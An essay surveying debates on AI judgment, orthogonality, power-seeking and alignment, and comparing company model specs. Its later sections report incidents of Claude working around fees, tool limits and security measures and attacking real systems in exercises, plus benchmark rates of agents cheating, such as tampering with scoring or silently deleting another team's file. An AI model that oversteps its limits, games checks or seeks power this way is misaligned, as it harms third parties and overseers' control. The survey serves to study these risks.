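*TASTE* relies on ten people's preferences, while *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses the later work of whole research communities. Six models received literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from machines rated the models' proposals closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind it in expected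 success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably not good ideas that people had missed. The comparison somewhat favours people, because many human ideas that fail never become papers.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) is more favourable to the models. It describes a model that learned from citations to predict which research would have more influence, and that also did well on later papers and in fields it had not trained on. But citations are a doubtful standard. *TastyBench*, an earlier test that also used them, found that the models of its time were bad at predicting them, and its conclusion suggests that the measure is flawed.

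### Proofs and understanding

Models have done best in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), Mowshowitz mentioned a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude helped produce the proof, which is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

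Checking such a proof is pure calculation, but finding one requires choosing well among the enormous number of moves that the rules of logic permit at every step. The rules don't determine which moves lead to a proof. Mathematicians have long called the ability to choose well among them judgment, and Dreyfus thought that no program could pick out what mattered in this way. A system that can find such a proof has this ability or something equivalent. It is still calculating, because a fixed mechanism produces each word, so the same process both calculates and makes the choices that the rules of logic leave open.

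A mathematician could accept all this and still object that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving famous problems is only a proxy for it. A company that uses such problems as a benchmark may get better at solving them while neglecting understanding.

The history of mathematics supports this objection. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but his attempt led to ideas that changed number theory. A correct proof from which nobody learned anything might be worth less than his failed attempt. But people can also learn from a machine's proof if they study it, and knowing that a theorem is true is useful even before they understand why.

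Someone can make this objection and still accept that the machines judged which step to take. The dispute is about what mathematics is for, and about choosing a goal because it is easy to measure. Further proofs could not settle it, because the objector thinks solving more problems is not enough.

### Three readings of the evidence

A defender of the critics can point out that models do very well where a computer can check the answer, and much worse where someone has to decide what a good answer would be. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report that AI agents found training methods that reduced ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery, all of which public tests could already measure. The agents had no such test for choosing which proposal to pursue, and their choices were close to guessing. Hong (2026), in *How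 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, which is Smith's distinction in everyday words.

The pattern is real, but a simpler explanation is that developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, while they have few reliable examples of good research judgment to give it. People also learn more slowly when nobody tells them whether they were right. The ten safety researchers agreed with one another no better than chance on first reading, but we would not conclude from this that they were only calculating.

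Those who think that language models refute the critics can point out that critics kept naming things machines would not do, from interpreting an ambiguous "pen" to playing good chess, and that machines kept doing them. Smith wrote that judgment was missing from every approach "on the horizon" in 2019, shortly before language models began to do much of what he had used the word to describe. This argument is convincing against critics who predicted that machines would lack certain skills. But Smith's conditions for judgment are not a list of skills, and critics who said that machines ought not to decide certain cases, or that nothing matters to machines, were not predicting what machines could do.

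A third approach is to assess the four senses of judgment separately. Models already apply rules to cases as well as trained people do in some areas of law, so the claim that they cannot do it is false. The evidence on whether they can weigh goods that have no common unit of measurement is poor on both sides. It is a bad sign when a model's verdict changes with the order of the proposals, but the experts' own weightings conflict, and there is no correct answer to check the model's verdict against.

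Models can produce arguments for and against a goal, and the prompt experiment suggests that they assess research more as the experts do when they are not given a goal first. The tests do not cover whether a model would ever object, without being asked, that a question was not worth answering. Fenoglio is right that improving a model does not enable it to answer for a decision, because it would still lack a position among people who could hold it to account.

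This reading fits the evidence best, but Smith would reject it. He thought that deference, commitment and concern belong together, and that someone who applies a rule without caring whether it fits the case has not really applied it. But accepted judges often fall short of this standard. If a bored magistrate who applies the right rule has still judged, then caring about the case is not necessary for judging in that sense, though it may be necessary for judging well over a whole career.

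### What a failed test can show

Critics often cite low scores when arguing that language models are the wrong kind of thing to exercise judgment. Results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show the risk of relying on such scores. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% at its launch, although people could solve every game. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With the second set-up, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. A critic who had taken the first scores as proof of a difference in kind would have had to withdraw the claim or explain why preserving the model's reasoning between requests closed most of the remaining gap.

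Such failures prove little, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that language models are the wrong kind of thing to judge research and that they are the right kind but not yet good at it. She gives the current best model a 90% chance of failing a test like *TASTE* if the first view is true, and 80% if the second is. If the model fails, the odds go from 1:1 to 90:80, and her confidence in the first view rises only from 50% to 53%, because failure was likely on both views. If it passes, the odds go to 10:20, and her confidence falls to 33%.

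Some critics would not change their minds even if a model passed the test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the divide between judgment and calculation remains when the outputs are accurate, and Fenoglio says that no behaviour could cross it. They may hold this position, but then a model's failure cannot support it either. In the calculation, holding it means giving a model the same chance of failing under both views, so no score changes the odds.

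A failure supports a claim about language models as a kind only if its explanation lies in something they all share. The effect of order may be such a failure. Song and colleagues cite research that traces it partly to the design of these networks, in which each word can draw only on the words before it, and they class such biases as fundamental. But at least part of the effect varies from one model to another. If the design were the whole explanation, better models should be affected as badly as the others, whereas in Baig and colleagues' results, the models that changed their answers least tended to score highest.

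Success on a test can also be misleading. Song and colleagues describe tests of whether a model understands that another person may hold a false belief. Typically, the model must say what someone will expect to find in a mislabeled box. GPT-3, a model from 2020, mostly failed these tests. Later models solved many of the standard versions but could still fail after small changes to the story. Critics who now say that models only reckon could take up McCarthy's old challenge by publishing the altered stories before the next model comes out and predicting which ones it will get wrong.

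## AI risk and intelligence as means–ends optimization

Many writers who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity define intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. They argue that a machine with enough of this skill would be dangerous, and do not ask whether it judges. Their definition is close to what Horkheimer called subjective reason, so his attack on it ought to bear on their argument. People disagree about whether the attack refutes the argument, fails to address it, supports it, or applies only to the remedy that AI researchers propose.

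### A score for any agent

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit people, dogs and machines alike. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected experts' definitions, took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to learn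 from the rewards what to do.

An agent's intelligence is its expected total reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58.

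Suppose there are only two environments. One is a coin game with a two-bit program, which has a weight of 1/4. The other is a hospital with a four-bit program and a weight of 1/16, where the agent earns a reward for each patient it treats correctly. (Real programs would be far longer.)

| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in hospital | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225 |
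| Specialist | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.075 + 0.0625 = 0.1375 |

The generalist scores higher, though it is a much worse doctor. Legg and Hutter likewise give Deep Blue a very low score because it could only play chess.

Suppose the hospital rewards the agent for putting patients into beds in alphabetical order instead of treating them. If each agent sorts patients as well as it treated them, and the hospital's program stays the same length, the scores do not change. The new program may be shorter, since it need not specify which treatments are correct. If it is one bit shorter, the hospital's weight doubles to 1/8, and the specialist's score rises from 0.1375 to 0.2. An agent that stopped sorting to help a choking patient would lose reward, and so would count as less intelligent. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an environment that rewards an agent merely for doing something different from last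 time, so the best strategy is to alternate between up and down forever.

They would not see this as a fault, because they wanted to measure ability, and someone who plays a silly game well is still a good player. They allowed that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but thought its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in making decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The weights can change which agent wins. If the two environments counted equally, the specialist would win by 1.3 to 1.2. Legg and Hutter call their measure free of subjective criteria, though they admit that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference computer used to measure the programs. As with Marcuse's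 hospitals, someone has to decide what counts before calculating the result.

### Bostrom, Simon and Horkheimer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a similar way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at getting a surgeon to operate without anaesthetic on a Tuesday to avoid a sore arm on Wednesday. Bostrom writes that the man might lack some sensitivity to "objective reason"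 and still be very intelligent.

Horkheimer used the same phrase for the kind of reason he thought modern people had given up. He defined the other kind as the ability to calculate probabilities and so match means to a given end, which is almost the same as Bostrom's definition of intelligence.

Herbert Simon, who helped to write the General Problem Solver, thought there was only one kind of reason. In a passage from *Reason in Human Affairs* (Simon, 1983) that Boris Smus quotes, he calls reason "wholly instrumental" because we can use it at best to work out how to get somewhere, never where to go. According to the epigraph to *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024), reason operates only after it has received some values to achieve and some facts about the world.

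Simon also proposed the unpleasant exercise of reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* analytically, as if preparing for a debate. IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One’s Thinking* (2022) reprints his proposal. Most readers would reject many of Hitler's supposed facts, such as his explanation of Europe's economic troubles. Simon thought the exercise showed how little reasoning can do in isolation, because a reader who accepted all of Hitler's supposed facts and values might find few mistakes in the steps from them to his conclusions.

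Horkheimer had noticed much the same thing about dictators and concluded that something had gone wrong with reason. Simon concluded only that people should not expect reason to supply their values. Bostrom's definition of intelligence commits him to neither conclusion, because he is choosing what a word means. Someone can use the word his way and still believe that people have another ability, with a different name, for deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

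### The argument for AI risk

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He suspects that people resist the thesis because they have met only human minds. He writes that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us, are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

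We may be able to predict some of an agent's subgoals even if we know nothing about its final goal. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2007) that almost any goal-seeking system will try to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources. Bostrom calls such subgoals convergent, because many final goals lead to them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, will make fewer if someone switches it off or changes its goal.

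A modest goal does not necessarily prevent this. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it makes them and calculates a 99% chance that it counted correctly. A second check raises this to 99.9%, and a third to 99.99%. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the machine has no other goal and checking has no downside, it will go on checking and acquiring equipment to check with.

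The argument for AI risk can then run as follows:

1. An agent can be extremely good at finding means, whatever its final goal.
2. For most final goals, it helps an agent to stay in operation, keep its goal and acquire power and resources.
3. People will build agents capable enough to do these things even if other people try to stop them.
4. Before such an agent starts work, nobody can be confident that its goals will lead it to leave humanity safe.
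5. Building one therefore risks a catastrophe for humanity, possibly extinction.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why the argument includes both the first and the fourth lines. If intelligence guaranteed good goals, developers would only have to make their machines intelligent. Since it may not, developers have to give the machines good goals by some other method, and the fourth line is the claim that this is hard. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be.

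*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people go from claiming that a very intelligent machine could have a terrible goal to claiming that it probably would. The objection is fair to some uses of the orthogonality thesis. A shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, but that is too unlikely to plan for. In the version above, the first line claims only a possibility, so the fourth has to establish how likely the danger is. Bostrom says in a note that his thesis is about logical possibility. But he also guesses, without much argument, that it would be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

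### Would a superintelligence question its goal?

Horkheimer thought that reason, properly understood, can judge whether ends are worth pursuing. If he was right, a machine that excelled at every kind of reasoning might recognize that making paperclips is not worth destroying a planet.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build on this thought to accuse writers on AI risk of equivocation, because they use "intelligence" in two senses. When these writers say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean a machine that outdoes people in virtually every domain, as Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014. When they say that intelligence can be combined with any goal, they mean only skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. Human beings are intelligent in the wider sense, and they sometimes reflect on their goals and change them.

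Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To become dangerous, it has to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery. Either realisation requires it to think about things outside the game, so they ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child often realises that something matters more than winning, and lets the child win.

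The most thorough reply is Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Häggström agrees that the program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. But he argues that intelligence includes the ability to reject false statements, and if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it is false that killing everyone would be bad.

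Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely change its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maker compares its goal with that of protecting ecosystems. Its only standard for comparison is the number of paperclips, and switching goals would almost always lead to fewer of them, so it does not switch. But if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker switched, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the paperclip maker would calculate that switching was worthwhile.

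Horkheimer had given almost the same account of subjective reason, which can compare two aims only as means to a third. He was criticizing modern people, whereas Häggström is predicting how a machine would behave. Häggström's prediction depends on whether anyone could build a mind that reasons this way about everything, not on whether reasoning this way is good.

People do not seem to reason like this. Dewey thought that they revise their ends as they find out what the means involve. Häggström agrees that human goals are flexible, but suggests that this is because people do not know clearly what their final goals are. The closest human equivalent he can find to the paperclip maker is an addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. But many addicts, unlike the paperclip maker, wish they did not want the drug, which suggests that even very single-minded people retain some ability to criticise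 what they pursue.

Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if three claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Someone who thinks the first claim is 60% likely, the second 70% likely if the first is true, and the third 30% likely if both are true should give the combination a probability of only about 13%. Even if all three are true, humanity might not be safe. If the objectively right aim is to produce as much pleasure as possible, a moral machine might use the matter in human bodies to make something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom has discussed a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the remaining galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

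*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* sides with moral realism, putting the chance that there are objective moral truths at about 85%. It adds a wager, arguing that if there are no such truths, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. The 85% estimate applies only to the first of Häggström's three conditions. A follower of Hume would reject the wager, because people who think values depend on desires still have a strong desire not to die.

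*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, without relying on moral truth, that evolved intelligence comes with values already in it, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that an absolute separation between intelligence and values is unrealistic. This is plausible for animals, but the values that come with intelligence can be bad for others, as a tiger's are for deer. At most, the argument shows that an intelligent machine would have some values, and a machine trained by developers does not acquire them the way an animal does.

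Müller and Cannon's charge works against anyone who thinks a machine could surpass people at everything, including ethical reflection, but assumes it would never reflect on its goal. The charge fails if a machine could be dangerous while surpassing people only at planning, engineering and persuasion. Müller and Cannon themselves conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe.

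### Capability under another name

None of the five lines of the risk argument contains the word "intelligence", so none would change if everyone spoke only of capability, the ability to bring things about. A virus can kill millions of people without reasoning at all. Bostrom chose his definition partly because he wants to predict what different systems would do, and a machine that falls short of full rationality could still be very powerful.

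Horkheimer's critique does not rule out a machine that is capable enough to deceive people but not wise. To deceive people, the machine would have to understand them well, including what they think is right, but it could understand their values without sharing them. A confidence trickster does this when he uses his victims' consciences against them.

The second line of the argument is easier to attack. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

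- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Evidence for the first claim therefore does not establish the other two.

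Suppose an agent values the discovery of a cancer drug at 100 and could raise its chance of success from 60% to 90% by seizing a laboratory. The better odds add 30 to its expected utility, so it will seize the laboratory if it values the seizure itself at −20, but not if it values it at −50. Anyone predicting a catastrophe therefore has to show that a capable agent would give far too little weight to the harm it did to people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. He thinks the usual arguments do not show this.

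This objection does not depend on objective reason. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he wants several things, and Hume could have given the same explanation. A machine that used reason only to find means might be restrained in the same way if it had enough ends and the right ones.

Tarsney defends a weaker version of the second line. He represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by treating them as random. For example, one door leads to outcome A, while another leads to a choice between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent has a two in three chance of preferring the second door. But if the first door leads to a choice between A and D, each door offers two outcomes, and we cannot predict which door the agent will choose. Tarsney therefore concludes that the idea of convergent power-seeking contains some truth but may often be little use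 for prediction. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is like a door that leads to every outcome.

People worry most about that case, so Tarsney's result supports the risk argument more than it may seem to. The result still depends on the agent maximising expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the common argument that any agent with enough training will meet it.

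Thorstad also tried to get evidence from a language model, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and asked if it would do the same. It refused on the ground that its purpose was to save lives. This suggests that the model had learned to connect curing cancer with other aims that nobody had listed for it. But the model had nothing to lose by refusing in conversation, and people who commit fraud will also say that fraud is wrong. An agent's behaviour when it could gain from causing harm is much better evidence.

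### Strawberries and corporations

Some people read the paperclip story and conclude that Horkheimer and the writers on AI risk are worried about the same thing. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known comparison of this kind, though he compared the machine with companies and not with anything in Horkheimer. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) takes up Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields.

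Chiang replied that such machines already exist and that we call them corporations. Salon (2017) quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He argued that they imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because that is how they run their businesses. He thought that corporations and such machines both lack insight. In an extract in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he wanted corporations to recognise the consequences of their behaviour, just as a superintelligent AI ought to realise that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. Lloyd quotes him as finding it ironic that people proposed to make AI "friendly" when society had failed to teach corporations any ethics.

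Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objects that Chiang relies on projection, in which people attribute their own faults to others. Even if Chiang is right about why Musk is afraid, this does not show that the fear is mistaken. A burglar who worries about burglars because he is one should still lock his door.

Chiang's comparison also undermines his own view of superintelligence. Corporations employ many intelligent people, yet some have kept selling a product after their own scientists told them it was killing customers. This fits the orthogonality thesis better than the view that intelligence is enough to make an agent question its goal. Chiang could answer that a corporation has no mind of its own, so its employees' insight never becomes the corporation's. That would save his view of machines, but corporations would then be a poor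 guide to what a machine with a mind would do.

A corporation is also the less dangerous of the two. Its employees can resign or talk to a journalist, it needs customers, and it is subject to the courts. A machine that could do without people would have none of these limits. But corporations already exist, and they build the machines. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang later said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's version of the risk argument, which Thorstad examines, includes the related premise that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents. Someone who accepts this premise has a reason to want both safer machines and stricter rules for companies.

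Horkheimer and Bostrom agree that if nobody has examined the end, skill at finding means becomes more dangerous as it grows. Wiener had already said so about machines. But Bostrom worries about a machine that has the wrong goal, while Horkheimer worried about people who no longer believed that reason could show a goal to be wrong. If developers built a machine that gave everyone exactly what they wanted, much of Bostrom's worry would go away. Horkheimer would still ask whether what they wanted was worth having, and would not expect the machine's users to have an answer.

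### Alignment as preference satisfaction

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the task of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. One common method starts with people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

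P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

They then train the model to give answers with high scores. Suppose a man asks whether his novel is any good, and 60 out of 100 raters prefer a frank answer to a gentle one. The formula gives the frank answer a lead of about 0.41 points. A system that only maximised the score would be frank every time, although 40 raters preferred the gentle answer. The scores also don't record why the raters chose as they did. Some may have thought the man had a right to the truth, and others may have preferred the frank answer just because it was shorter.

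Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the general approach preferentist because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values, and rationality as the satisfaction of preferences. They object that preferences leave out much of what people mean by words such as "honest" or "kind", and that a single utility scale cannot represent values that share no unit, as with the careers in law and music. They also argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. The theory therefore gives no grounds for rejecting the preferences of the industrialists planning a coup.

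The last of these objections is close to Horkheimer's. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (1995) had similarly used his distinction against economists, contrasting the search for means with determining what preferences one ought to hold. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards. This proposal does not return to a rational order of the universe, and is much closer to Habermas. A medical assistant, for example, would follow standards that patients, doctors and hospitals had agreed on, even if a particular patient would rather hear something else.

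A defender of preferences can reply that negotiated standards only give developers a different target to optimise. Developers still have to train a model to follow the standards, which means raising some score, and the model might learn to score well without following them. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid optimisation altogether, but it does not affect the claim that people should choose the target by arguing about what is right rather than by adding up what they already want.

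Relying on roles is a problem when the role itself is bad. The standards for a good assistant in a secret police office might include discretion and speed. Zhi-Xuan's group can answer that the prisoners are also stakeholders and would never agree to such standards. But then the moral objection depends on the requirement of agreement rather than on the role, and somebody has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and what to do when stakeholders cannot agree.

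*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the orthogonality thesis and proposes adding a separate layer to AI systems that would judge whether a goal is worth optimising before the rest of the system pursues it. In the example of the hospital that rewards alphabetical order, this layer ought to stop the sorting. It is hard to say what standard the layer would use. If its designers give it a list of acceptable goals, it will be only as good as the list. If it must work out for itself which goals are worthwhile, it needs the ability whose existence Horkheimer and Hume dispute. The paper admits that wisdom is harder to measure than intelligence, so it would also be hard to tell whether the layer worked.

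Russell, a preferentist in this sense, answers the critics differently. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what these are. Suppose such a machine gives a plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected utility is 8 − 4 = 4. If it asks first, and the owner approves good plans and stops bad ones, the expected utility is 8. The machine therefore has a reason to ask and to let the owner switch it off, even though it only maximises expected utility. This is a strong reply because it shows that an optimiser can leave the appraisal of ends to people, but it works only if people appraise ends well. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 2, and the machine does better to go ahead without her.

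## Rules, goals and judgment in the instructions given to AI models

In Russell's design, the owner judges the machine's goals. Companies that build language models have to decide how much of that judgment to leave to the model. Some have published long documents on how their models should behave, and because they also train the models to follow these documents, they can try to build in a preference for judgment over rules, or the reverse. Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued about what computers should be allowed to decide before any computer could decide much, and these companies now make that choice when they design their models.

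### Three documents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies most on judgment. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wants the model to weigh the considerations in each case and reach "more holistic judgments about what to do". One reason it gives is that Claude is very capable, so Anthropic wants to trust it as people trust experienced senior professionals, who don't work from a checklist. The other is that narrow rules may teach the model the wrong lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone is upset, even when this doesn't help them, might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

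Anthropic accepts that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to spot. It therefore keeps a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping someone make weapons capable of mass casualties, however good the argument seems.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets up a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built a product on the model, then those of the user. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, calls this approach deontological, meaning that it starts from duties rather than from what would have the best results. OpenAI's larger goal is to benefit humanity, but *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A model that did pursue it could overrule its users whenever it calculated that doing so would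 benefit humanity.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released for comment in September 2026, is the strictest. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, and it requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the reason is to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, so nobody can yet say how well it works. The company plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

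### One request

Suppose a charity worker asks an AI agent for a table of the latest inspection results for all 300 care homes in a county, by five o'clock. The council's website gives each visitor 50 free records a day and charges for more. After 50 records, the agent finds a fault in the site that would let it collect the rest without paying.

The answer is quickest to reach under Microsoft's draft. The fee is a rule there, so the agent hands over 50 records and reports that it could not finish the task.

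OpenAI's chain of command takes longer to apply because it does not include the council. The *Model Spec* tells models to treat the text of a web page as information, not as an instruction, so the notice about the fee does not bind the agent as an order from the user would. The agent has to consider the harm to the council and what the charity worker authorised. A request for a table is not permission to evade a fee, so the agent would probably stop and ask whether the charity wants to pay.

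Under Anthropic's constitution, the agent would ask what a conscientious professional would do. A good research assistant would hand over the 50 records, explain the limit and suggest ringing the council, which might well give a charity the whole table for free. The constitution also says that Claude can report that it sees no way to do a task as specified, and that this is much better than subverting a safeguard.

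All three documents therefore lead to much the same result, and a harder case is needed to show how they differ. Suppose the care homes have received a contaminated medicine, and the agent needs their telephone numbers from the same site. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent still stops at 50 and tells someone. Anthropic's approach lets it weigh the residents' lives against a small fee, though under the constitution Claude should also prefer cautious steps, such as raising the alarm, to drastic action of its own. Aristotle's good judge, who decides as the lawmaker would have if present, would surely take the numbers.

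But a model that may make exceptions will sometimes make bad ones. The clinicians who did worse than simple formulas were also free to make exceptions. Their record supports Microsoft's choice as long as models are no better than those clinicians at recognising a real exception. That support is weaker where a wrong refusal could lead to deaths.

### What models did

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of cases in which Claude departed from the behavior developers ask for in these documents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead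 of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The report is a collection of incidents, so it can't show how often Claude behaves like this.

The link-shortening cases also show why applying a ban on workarounds takes some judgment. A limit in a tool may be a security measure, or it may be a defect that nobody has fixed yet. Shortening a link defeats a security measure but is a sensible response to a defect. A model that must never work around a rule still has to decide which kind of limit it has met, just as Hart's park official has to decide whether roller skates count as vehicles.

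Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents over the summer, in which Claude attacked real systems while working on cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic reported that the models never deviated from trying to solve their assigned exercise, and that in some cases they tried to stop. It then altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real. Given the altered record, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack.

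### Cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

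These are some of the results, with the Claude and Grok figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
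| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

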